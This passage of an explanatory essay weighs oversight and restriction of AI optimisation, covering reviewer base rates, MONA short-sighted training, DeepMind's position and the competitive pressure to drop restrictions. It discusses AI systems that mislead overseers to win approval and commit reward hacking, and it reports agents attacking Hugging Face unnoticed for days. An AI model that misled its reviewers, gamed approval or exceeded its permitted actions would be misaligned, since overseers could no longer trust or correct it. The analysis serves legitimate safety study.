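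Searching through many plans also gives bad ones more chances to get past the reviewer. Suppose a system generates 1,000 plans, of which one is good, and the reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. On average, 0.9 good plans and 10 bad ones pass, so only about 8% of approved plans are good. The share would be even lower if the system had learned what reviewers like. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer, since a system can still earn approval that way. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the system explain its actions may make it more likely to mislead.

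### The case against restriction

Dharna and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as aligning AI with human values without making it less creative. They mention automated systems that proposed experiments researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. A system limited to what physicists would normally try might never have suggested them. Staying close to human behaviour isn't always safe either. If doctors tend to give too much of a drug, a system that stays close to their habits will too.

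Proposing an experiment is much less risky than running a hospital or an army, because scientists can examine the idea before anyone acts on it. Developers could let a system suggest anything and restrict only its actions. This works for quantum optics, where a failed experiment does little harm. It helps less when a system gives a military commander a surprising plan that she can neither evaluate nor test.

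Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on how hard a system optimises. It expects a "significant performance cost" because such limits weaken all of a system's planning, not just the dangerous part. It is more favourable to short-sighted training like MONA, which needn't reduce performance over short periods. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend even MONA for ordinary systems of the time. They advised developers to monitor more closely first, because they thought people could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. Eighteen months later, OpenAI took several days to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. Farquhar and colleagues also made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable, which would include most high-stakes settings.

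Competition can push developers to drop restrictions even when they would all be better off keeping them. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to restrict their system. If only one does, the other gains 20 at its expense. If neither does, the gains cancel out. Each unrestricted system also adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which each rival would lose 1,000, which is an average loss of 10 each. Whatever the other does, a rival is 10 better off on average if it drops the restriction, because this improves its competitive position by 20 and adds only 10 to its own expected loss. But if both drop it, each is 20 worse off on average than if both had kept it.

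If each rival would lose 3,000 in the disaster, using an unrestricted system would raise its owner's expected loss by 30 and bring a gain of only 20. Each rival would then do better to keep the restriction, even without an agreement. Competitive pressure is therefore most dangerous when rivals underestimate the harm or when most of it falls on other people. A law or treaty could change these incentives, but inspectors would need a way to tell whether a system was restricted.
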